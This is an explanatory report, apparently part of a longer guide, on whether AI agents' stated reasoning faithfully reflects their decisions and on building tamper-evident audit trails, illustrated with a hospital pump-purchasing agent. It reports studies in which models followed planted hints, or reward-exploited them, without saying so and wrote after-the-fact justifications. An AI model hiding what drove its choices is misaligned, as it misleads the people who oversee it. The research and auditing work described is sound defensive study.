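Suppose the trace of the pump run contains the sentence "I recommend supplier A because it has the lowest total cost." A does cost less than B over three years. But shopping agents also favour products because of their position on a page. An agent with that bias could have written the same sentence after picking A because A came first in its notes.

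Stated reasoning is the explanation an agent writes for its choice, before or after making it. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the choice. Many models now write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers can easily mistake it for a record of the model's computation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

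### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added to the question that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

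faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose the hospital group asks a model 100 purchasing questions, each with and without a line saying which supplier the finance director prefers. The model switches to the director's choice in 40 cases, and its reasoning mentions the director in 10 of them. The faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 cases don't count because the line didn't change the answer.

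*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) made this test well known. As Young reports the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and got higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average over 10,276 influenced answers was 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates also depend on the method used to judge the answers. One automatic method found that 97.3% of the answers influenced by the professor's opinion acknowledged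 it, while another found 53.9%. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the details of the test.

In Young's study, models acknowledged a hint from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. An agent that finds last year's recommendation of supplier A in its memory might similarly follow it without mentioning it.

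The final answers mentioned hints much less often than the reasoning did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers are short, so this needn't be concealment, but a manager who sees only the finished report would miss most of these acknowledgments. (Some vendors withhold the reasoning, which leaves the manager with nothing else.)

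### Tests without planted hints

Supplier data rarely contains professors' opinions, but an "Overall Pick" label on a web page has a similar effect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking 15 models pairs of opposite questions that can't both have the same correct answer.

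For example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, arguing that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but the two are inconsistent. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126.

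The share of the 4,834 pairs that were unfaithful ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are not comparable with those from hint tests, which count only answers that a hint changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also set strict criteria, including a difference of at least 50 percentage points in accuracy between the two questions. They acknowledge that the inconsistency may instead arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. The models are now old, but the method is still useful. A manager could ask an agent whether A's pumps are more reliable than B's, then ask in a fresh run whether B's are more reliable than A's.

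Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

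gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide.

But much of that information didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. If so, that knowledge adds only a few percentage points, and most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

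Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Hard tasks and written reasoning

Hint tests may be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the models, but an incomplete explanation doesn't help a manager much if it omits the influence that changed the recommendation.

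METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, also argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text, so if a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which an observer can read.

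To test this, METR gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others needed working out, such as a sum hidden in a record of software changes. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

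METR then used another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the reasoning whether a clue had played a part. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It was almost as accurate on simple clues, which the models often didn't mention.

The count of three depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which allows reasoning to work through a clue without identifying it as a clue. Under a strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention clues more often.

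The two sets of results are compatible because comparing costs over five years requires working out, while following a professor's opinion doesn't. The pump agent's reasoning is therefore more likely to show how it calculated the costs than to show any preference for a familiar brand or the first supplier on the list.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions inside two large open models. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, while the text still read as if the model were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started close to chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. The contrast was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than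 for GPT-OSS 120B.

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning. It can also get worse from one model to the next, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasons before and after an action

The rule in *State Farm* against reasons supplied afterwards comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC then approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but required the managers to give up those shares at cost plus 4% interest.

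The SEC found no fraud and based its order on principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Court held that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The SEC then argued that its own experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. That might have been a good reason, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because it was not the reason the SEC had given for the order.

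The opinion still lets an appeals court uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court's reasons were wrong. An agency's order is different because it can depend on a judgment that only the agency, not a court, may make. The hospital group could make a similar distinction. The agent's reasons matter less if it chose A on cost, because anyone can redo the calculation. But if it chose A because A's technicians seemed "more responsive", the group can't check the choice that way and needs to know what the agent based that impression on.

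Under *Chenery*, a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency stated, but does not establish that those were its real reasons. When the case came back to the Court in 1947, Justice Murphy noted that the SEC had "recast its rationale" and reached the same result, and this time the Court upheld the order.

A language model's stated reasons may be more faithful if it writes them before its answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) conjectured that such reasoning is more likely to reveal how the model decides, because the model then produces its answer with that reasoning in its context. An explanation written afterwards only has to make an existing answer look sensible.

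Written reasoning can affect what an agent does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision in a simple grid world and inserted it into another. They then forced the agent to act, and its action followed the inserted reasoning.

A model may already favour an action before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two small open models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

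The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. When the decision changed, the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new one. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music when its activity was left unaltered, but gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 after the intervention.

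*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that a probe could detect some answers in the model's internal signals before the reasoning began, and that altering the same signal changed the answer. Neither experiment compares early and late reasons directly. Together with the results on hard questions, they suggest that writing reasons first helps when the model needs the text to reach its decision. An early reason may still be a rationalization if the model already favours an option.

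An early record is still useful because it preserves what the agent said. If A's pumps start to fail next year, nobody can replace "lowest cost" with a reason that sounds better in hindsight. The record also lets a program compare the stated decision with the action that followed. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold depending on the method used to extract the decision from the text. Having the agent enter its decision in a separate field avoids that problem.

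### Observations and testimony

A practical rule is to treat logged events as observations and stated reasons as testimony. The software that runs the tools records events outside the model, such as the agent opening A's price page at 10:42. If the agent writes that it chose A for its price, we know from the record that it wrote this, but not whether price was the reason.

The two can look alike in a log, so it helps to record who or what wrote each entry.

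| Entry in the pump record | Written by | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened A's price page at 10:42 | Tool software | Observation | Look at the saved copy of the page |
| Supplier E failed the 60-day delivery rule | Rule engine | Observation | Check the rule and E's delivery time |
| "D has no safety certificate" | Agent | Testimony | Look for a successful page load, then ask D |
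| "I compared all nine suppliers" | Agent | Testimony | Count the suppliers in the tool calls |
| "I chose A because it costs least" | Agent | Testimony | Change the price and rerun |

Observations can also mislead if the software leaves out events or records them wrongly. And testimony can be useful, since an agent's statement that it assumed a three-year service life tells the manager what to check. (A citation attached to a claim is partly testimony too, because the agent may have added it afterwards.)

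### Changing the cited factor and rerunning

Other records can confirm or contradict an agent's account of what it did, but testing its stated reasons requires an experiment. If the agent chose A for its low cost, making A expensive should change the choice.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, but the code used them differently. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", with no other change, reduced the mistake to 1 of 30 responses.

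Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15 points. They excluded results in between. An investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2 in model fees, though rerunning an agent with a long history would cost more.

The hospital group could do the same with the agent's final choice between A and B. These results are invented:

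| Change | Runs choosing A |
|---|---|
| None | 27 of 30 |
| A's price page reworded, same price | 26 of 30 |
| A's price raised by $400,000 | 25 of 30 |
| B listed before A | 9 of 30 |

At the higher price, A costs $250,000 more than B over three years, but the agent still nearly always chooses A. Listing B first affects the choice much more than raising the price does, although the agent never mentioned the order. The reworded page is a control, since some models change their answers after any small edit.

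With n runs in each condition, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares, p and q, is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The higher price lowers A's share by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 17 points, so the change could easily be due to chance. Listing B first lowers A's share by 60 points, with a margin of error of 20.

If the agent runs its searches again, it may find A's real price, so it is better to edit the price everywhere in the saved material and rerun only the final step. The model's version and settings should match those of the original run. An agent that can place orders should use a dummy purchasing system so that the test doesn't trigger real purchases.

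A genuine reason can fail the test if another reason would have been enough without it, as with two pages that contain the same figure. If A is both the cheapest supplier and the quickest to deliver, the group would have to remove each advantage separately, then both together. An edit can also change more than the tester intended. For example, the agent may treat a very high new price as a typing error.

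Tools for inspecting a model's internals are not yet an easy substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three such tools, and it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the transcript alone.

Reruns show how an agent tends to choose, which the hospital group needs to know before it relies on the recommendation, but they can't establish what caused the choice in the original run. An agent that picks A in 9 of 30 runs with B listed first may sometimes choose on price, and may have done so in the original run.

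## How is a reliable audit trail built?

To test whether price decided the choice of supplier A, the hospital group needs the exact material the agent had when it chose. The group can recover that material only if software saved it during the run, so it has to plan the audit trail before the agent starts. The group must choose which events to record, give each run and step an identifier, capture events outside the agent's control, link steps to their causes, protect the record, and make it searchable.

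No agreed standard covers all of this. Several proposals from 2026 are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format, and *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) covers permissions and refusals. Both are individual proposals that expire after six months and are marked as only "work in progress". No IETF group had adopted Sharif's draft, although its subtitle is "A Standard Logging Format".

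In May 2026 Kühlewind, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. The drafts are still useful as checklists, but a vendor can't truthfully advertise an "IETF-standard" audit trail on the strength of them. (ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, matters mainly for legal compliance.)

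### Choosing the events

Most logs record only actions that happen. If the purchasing system refuses an order because it exceeds the agent's spending limit, a log of completed orders won't show the attempt. *Signed Decision Records* therefore proposes recording every authorization decision and protecting the records of refusals as carefully as those of approvals.

Waiting causes a similar gap. Suppose the agent asks supplier D for a quote and D never replies. A log that records only replies would have no entry for D. An entry made when the agent started waiting would show that the request was still open, though not whether anyone at D was working on it.

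In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes a recording policy with three levels. Software always records approvals, rejected approvals, access to outside systems and policy exceptions. It records some other events, such as repeated failed tool calls or conflicting recommendations, when they suggest a risk. A separate component can also flag discussions that may matter later. Its choices could limit what an auditor sees without anyone noticing, so Brömme wants it to record them, with reasons.

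The timing of entries also matters. Sharif requires software to record a refusal before the blocked action would have run. An entry written afterwards may show that no payment went out, but it can't show that a spending check stopped the payment.

### Identifiers and independent capture

Every record needs its own identifier and its run's identifier. Otherwise, the group could mix up two pump comparisons from the same afternoon. Sharif's format also requires the version of the agent software but makes the model's identifier optional. A deployer should require both, since a vendor can change the model without changing the agent software.

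The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping the record. Sharif allows the agent to log its own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels, but recommends an independent recorder at the higher levels. One option is a gateway, a program that all the agent's requests must pass through. If the agent can reach the web only through the gateway, the gateway can record every page it opens. The supplier's system and the purchasing system can keep their own records as a further check.

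Logging code inside the agent is also easy to apply unevenly. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with a central component for reporting events. In the latest version studied, 68 of 200 source files bypassed this component with their own logging calls. Only 1 of the 17 files that dealt with human approvals was in the module dedicated to them. Yu also found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions.

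Yu's count covers only one framework and relied on searching for typical commands, so some of the 68 files may contain only debugging messages. But the share of files with scattered logging barely changed as the code grew from 91 files to 200, which suggests that developers kept following the old habit. With a gateway, logging doesn't depend on each developer remembering to add it. But a gateway doesn't record what happens inside the agent, so a cost calculation that never leaves the agent's software needs separate logging.

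### Linking steps by cause

A chronological log shows the order of events but not which event led to which. To record these links, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes two identifiers. All records that result from one request share a trace identifier, and each record has a parent identifier pointing to the event that prompted it.

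In one example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. Without linked records from all three agents, the traveller can't tell which one went wrong.

In Sharif's format, however, "parent" refers only to the previous record in the run, even if that record concerned a different supplier, so a parent isn't always a cause.

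In the pump run, the record of the failure to load D's certificate page could look like this:

```
Record:         run 0412, step 17
Time:           5 October 2026, 10:47:12 UTC
Written by:     web gateway
Caused by:      step 16, agent's request for D's certificate page
Event:          page fetch
Outcome:        timeout after 30 seconds; no content received
Retry possible: yes
Previous hash:  51c0...
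```

The last line helps protect the record, as explained below. The record contains no verdict on D because the gateway observed only that a page didn't arrive. Suppose the agent drops D at step 31, giving "no safety certificate" as the reason. If the record of step 31 lists step 17 as its cause, a reviewer can follow the link and find that the agent never saw the page.

Software can establish some causal links itself, such as which request produced which response. If the agent names the cause of its own decision, that link is only an unverified claim, so everything in the model's context at step 31 is worth saving as well.

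Matching records from different organizations don't necessarily show which event came first. Suppose the group's approval and A's order confirmation both list 1,000 pumps at the same price. This doesn't show that the approval came first, since the clocks may be wrong or someone may have approved the order afterwards. *Signed Decision Records* calls this correspondence without precedence.

One solution is for the approval to create an unpredictable code that A's system requires before accepting the order. The code didn't exist before the approval, so an order containing it must have come later, whatever the clocks show. The code should expire and work only once. Otherwise, an old approval could authorize a new order.

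### OpenTelemetry, PROV and PROV-AGENT

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project with common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a link to a parent span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to the model.

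A trace that follows these conventions can show that the agent called a model, then a search tool, then the model again, and how long each call took. Recording the text of the model's inputs and outputs is optional, so the deployer has to switch it on before the run. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but it may not include the particular purchase an auditor needs to check.

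According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the conventions were still in "Development" status in May 2026. Version 1.40 had recently added a span for retrieval, and version 1.37 had replaced the field that identifies the AI provider. A deployer should therefore record which version it uses, because a search for the new field name may miss older logs. The conventions don't provide standard fields for assumptions or rejected suppliers, though developers can add their own. They also don't protect the log against later changes.

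PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes where things came from rather than how software performed. It has three basic parts:

- **Entities** are things such as a saved web page, a table of costs or the finished report.
- **Activities** are things that happen over time, such as fetching a page or calculating a total.
- **Agents** are whoever bears responsibility, such as a person, an organization or a piece of software.

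Standard relations connect them. The report "was generated by" a writing activity that "used" the cost table. The table "was generated by" a calculation that "used" the saved copy of A's price page. A reader can follow these relations back from the $2.90 million in the report to the saved price page.

PROV is a general vocabulary, so it has no specific terms for prompts, models or tool calls. It also has no standard way to mark an activity as failed. A fetch that times out generates no page, so D can disappear from a diagram that traces only how the finished report was produced.

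PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025 for scientific workflows, adds some of the missing terms. It treats the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A reader can then trace a bad response forward to every later result that used it. PROV-AGENT can't show which passage in a prompt influenced the response, and it has no dedicated term for an excluded option. Like PROV, it describes relations but needs other software to protect the record.

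### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

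The idea is easiest to follow with a toy function that keeps only the last three digits of a sum:

h(i) = last three digits of (7 × h(i − 1) + record i)

Suppose four records contain the purchase prices per pump, and the chain starts from h(0) = 1. After the purchase, someone raises D's price from $2,200 to $2,750, so that A looks cheaper.

| Record | Original price | Original hash | Price after the edit | Recalculated hash |
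|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: supplier A | 2,000 | 007 | 2,000 | 007 |
| 2: supplier D | 2,200 | 249 | 2,750 | 799 |
| 3: supplier B | 2,600 | 343 | 2,600 | 193 |
| 4: supplier C | 2,900 | 301 | 2,900 | 251 |

For the original second record, the calculation is 7 × 7 + 2,200 = 2,249, so the hash is 249. With the false price, it is 7 × 7 + 2,750 = 2,799, so the hash is 799. A reviewer who repeats the calculation finds that the result doesn't match the stored 249. If the editor replaces 249 with 799, the mismatch moves to the third record, because its hash depends on the second record's hash.

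The toy function would be useless in practice because anyone could find another price that gives 249. SHA-256 prevents that. The software must also put each record in exactly the same format before hashing it, or a harmless change in the order of the fields would look like tampering.

A hash chain protects its last records less well than earlier ones, because if someone deletes the last three, the remaining records still fit together. Sharif's format therefore recommends a closing record with the number of records in the run, which must also include a hash covering the earlier links. A missing closing record can be a sign of deletion, but a crash can also cause it.

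### Signatures and outside witnesses

The owner of the log can defeat all these checks by changing D's price and recalculating every later hash, including those in the closing record, which takes moments on an ordinary computer. The new chain is internally consistent, and nobody can tell that it replaced another one unless they have a hash from the original.

Digital signatures help if someone other than the log's owner controls the signing key, because the owner then can't produce valid signatures for a rewritten chain. If the hospital group holds the key itself, it can sign the false version too.

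*Signed Decision Records* points out that the timing of a signature also matters. A signature made at the time of a decision covers what the system decided, while one made when an auditor asks for the record covers only what the database contains that day.

Recording the chain's final hash with an outside party makes later changes detectable. In the example, the group could send the final hash, 301, to an independent timestamping service as soon as the run ends. If the group later presents a chain ending in 251, the auditor will know that something has changed. The service receives only the hash, so the prices remain confidential.

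Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend transparency logs for important records. A transparency log is a list, usually run by another party, that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It returns a receipt for each entry, and its design prevents the operator from showing different histories to different auditors. They suggest registering records with several logs when one might be compromised.

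Getting an outside timestamp for every record separately would be slow. According to Sharif, signing a record takes about 1 to 2 milliseconds, but an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200. Timestamping 10,000 records one after another would therefore take between 8 and 33 minutes. Software usually collects records into batches instead and sends one hash per batch to be timestamped. Until that hash is sent, the owner can still change the records in the batch without leaving evidence.

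### Proving one record among a million

A Merkle tree makes large batches easy to check. The software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. It sends the root to the outside witness.

Suppose a batch has eight records and the group wants to prove that record 3 is in it. The auditor needs that record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor can then calculate the root from these and compare it with the one the witness holds.

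Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof needs one hash per level:

number of hashes = log₂(number of records), rounded up

For a million records, a Merkle proof needs 20 hashes, since log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. With a simple chain, an auditor who had only the final hash might have to process every later record to check an early one. The Merkle proof also lets the group show the auditor the record about D without revealing the other 999,999.

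### Completeness and truth

Tamper-evidence can show a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since a certain point, but not that the record is complete or that its contents are true. If the agent wrongly writes "D has no safety certificate" and the software hashes, signs and timestamps that sentence, the group can prove that the agent wrote it, not that it is true.

Brömme pairs each mechanism with what it can and can't establish. Applied to the pumps, the main ones are:

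| Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The saved price page matches the one the software hashed | Whether the price was right |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by 11:00 | When the agent opened the page |
| Signature | A particular key signed the approval | Whether the key's owner understood the purchase |
| Sequence numbers | The log lists step 17 after step 16 | Whether one step caused the other |
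| Independent logger | The fetch passed through the gateway | Whether other events bypassed it |

Each of these safeguards also depends on conditions outside the record. A signature proves little if someone has stolen the signing key, and a compromised logger can write false entries that pass every later check.

Brömme also proposes a rough measure of completeness:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that the policy requires, and M is the number of those events with a valid record in the trail. Suppose the group requires an outcome for each of nine suppliers, but the agent records none for the three whose websites it never opened. Then C = M/N = 6/9, or 67%. If the group took N from the log, it would count only six suppliers and get 6/6, or 100%. The list of expected events must therefore come from a source other than the log, such as the instruction or the gateway's own count of requests.

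Even a score of 100% covers only the events somebody expected. The agent could also have emailed supplier A through an account that the gateway didn't monitor, and the score wouldn't show it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge similar limits in their design, which can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

Some organizations may use another AI agent to check the trail. Brömme treats the checking agent's findings as claims that need their own evidence, and recommends using separate signing keys and having people regularly check samples. Brömme's model is conceptual and untested, so nobody yet knows how well C predicts real gaps.

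### Making the trail searchable

The trail needs an index of runs, suppliers, tools, model versions and outcomes, so that a reviewer can find out what happened to D without reading 10,000 records. One useful search would list every failed page fetch with no later success for the same page. It would find the failed fetch of D's certificate in seconds, along with any similar failures that the agent didn't report.

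Databases that are easy to search are often easy to change. Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the audit trail, one in an ordinary database for searching and one in a store that accepts new records but doesn't allow edits. Someone other than the agent's operator should control the second store, and software should compare the two every hour or day.

His format is seriously limited as a record of excluded options. To protect privacy, it bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and stores hashes of tool parameters and reasoning instead. It can record how many alternatives the agent considered, but it has no standard field for their names or the reasons for rejecting them. An auditor could confirm that a given page matches the logged hash but couldn't recover the page from the hash. To answer questions about D, the group would have to store the underlying material separately and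 link it to the trail by record identifiers.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with a complete trail, the group may not get the same report by running the agent again. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from a range of likely continuations. A setting can make the model always choose the most likely one, but the output can still vary slightly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A vendor's servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two continuations are almost equally likely, the resulting difference can change which one the model picks.

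The agent's environment also changes between runs. A supplier may update its prices, the search engine may rank pages differently, or the certificate page that failed to load before may now load. The vendor may also have replaced the model.

Small differences build up over a long run. If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of matching the previous run, the chance that all of them match is about 45% (0.98^40). One different search at step 3 can lead the agent to different suppliers.

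To replay a run, software steps through the saved prompts, tool results and model responses without calling the model again. This shows what happened, as far as the trail captured it, whereas rerunning the agent produces a new result.

Rerunning the agent with saved pages and the same model version brings its output closer to the original, but a dispute over the pumps could easily arise three years after the purchase. If the vendor has retired the model by then, only the saved responses will show what the agent wrote.

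## Can reviewers and investigators use the records?

Saved records help only if people can read them and draw the right conclusions. The purchasing manager may have half an hour to do this before signing the contract. An investigator does it after something has gone wrong, and sometimes has to search thousands of runs.

A reviewer can mistakenly accept a wrong output (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance). If A is the best supplier and the manager ignores the report because an AI agent wrote it, the hospital group loses money, just as it would by buying from the wrong company.

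Fok and Weld object in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that these definitions judge a decision by its outcome. A person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. They prefer to ask whether the reviewer relied on whoever was more likely to be right. This test is fairer to the manager, but it requires an estimate of how often the agent is right on this kind of task, and the group had tested its agent only on furniture.

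### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what helps people notice a wrong answer. In the study, 308 US adults each got eight yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves.

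The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, but more than two-thirds still followed the wrong answer. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so a manager who knows the pump market would probably do better.

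Whether to show an explanation as well as sources depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, the average accuracy of the people using it is:

sources only = 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

sources and explanation = 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. Above that, people do better on average with both, if they behave as they did in the experiment. But they also accept more of the wrong answers, which may matter more to the hospital group when it is making one large purchase.

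Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open more sources. But sources also made participants more confident even when Theta was wrong. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is often not true of the sources agents cite.

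Contradictions in the explanations helped participants a little in spotting wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions may account for part of this gap.

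These explanations were all under 180 words. Kim and colleagues warn that people may miss contradictions in text that is longer or more specialised, as most agent reports are. They suggest using software to find and highlight the contradictions. In the pump example, the software could flag a report that mentions nine suppliers on page 1 but compares only two on page 12.

In a smaller study by the same researchers, 9 of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. A reviewer who makes this mistake may treat a sensible argument for a decision as a record of how the agent made it.

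### Evidence for and against each option

A recommendation tends to fix the reader's attention on one option. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) therefore proposes "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. It helps the person rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against the others, and the person decides which of them to examine. The evidence can also be contrastive, which means it explains why one option might be better than another.

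For the pumps, the manager might see this instead of a recommendation:

| Supplier | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest purchase price | Costs more than D if the pumps last over two years; price may be out of date |
| B | Lowest maintenance cost; current written quote | Costs more than D if the pumps last under eight years |
| D | Cheapest of the three between two and eight years | Nobody has seen its safety certificate, because the page didn't load |

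The two experiments on this idea disagree. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured the evidence from each fact about the house with a standard formula:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 40% of manufacturers that are about to discontinue a pump charge as little as A does, but only 10% of other manufacturers do. The weight is log(0.4 / 0.1), or about 1.4 with natural logarithms, so A's low price is evidence that it will soon discontinue its pump.

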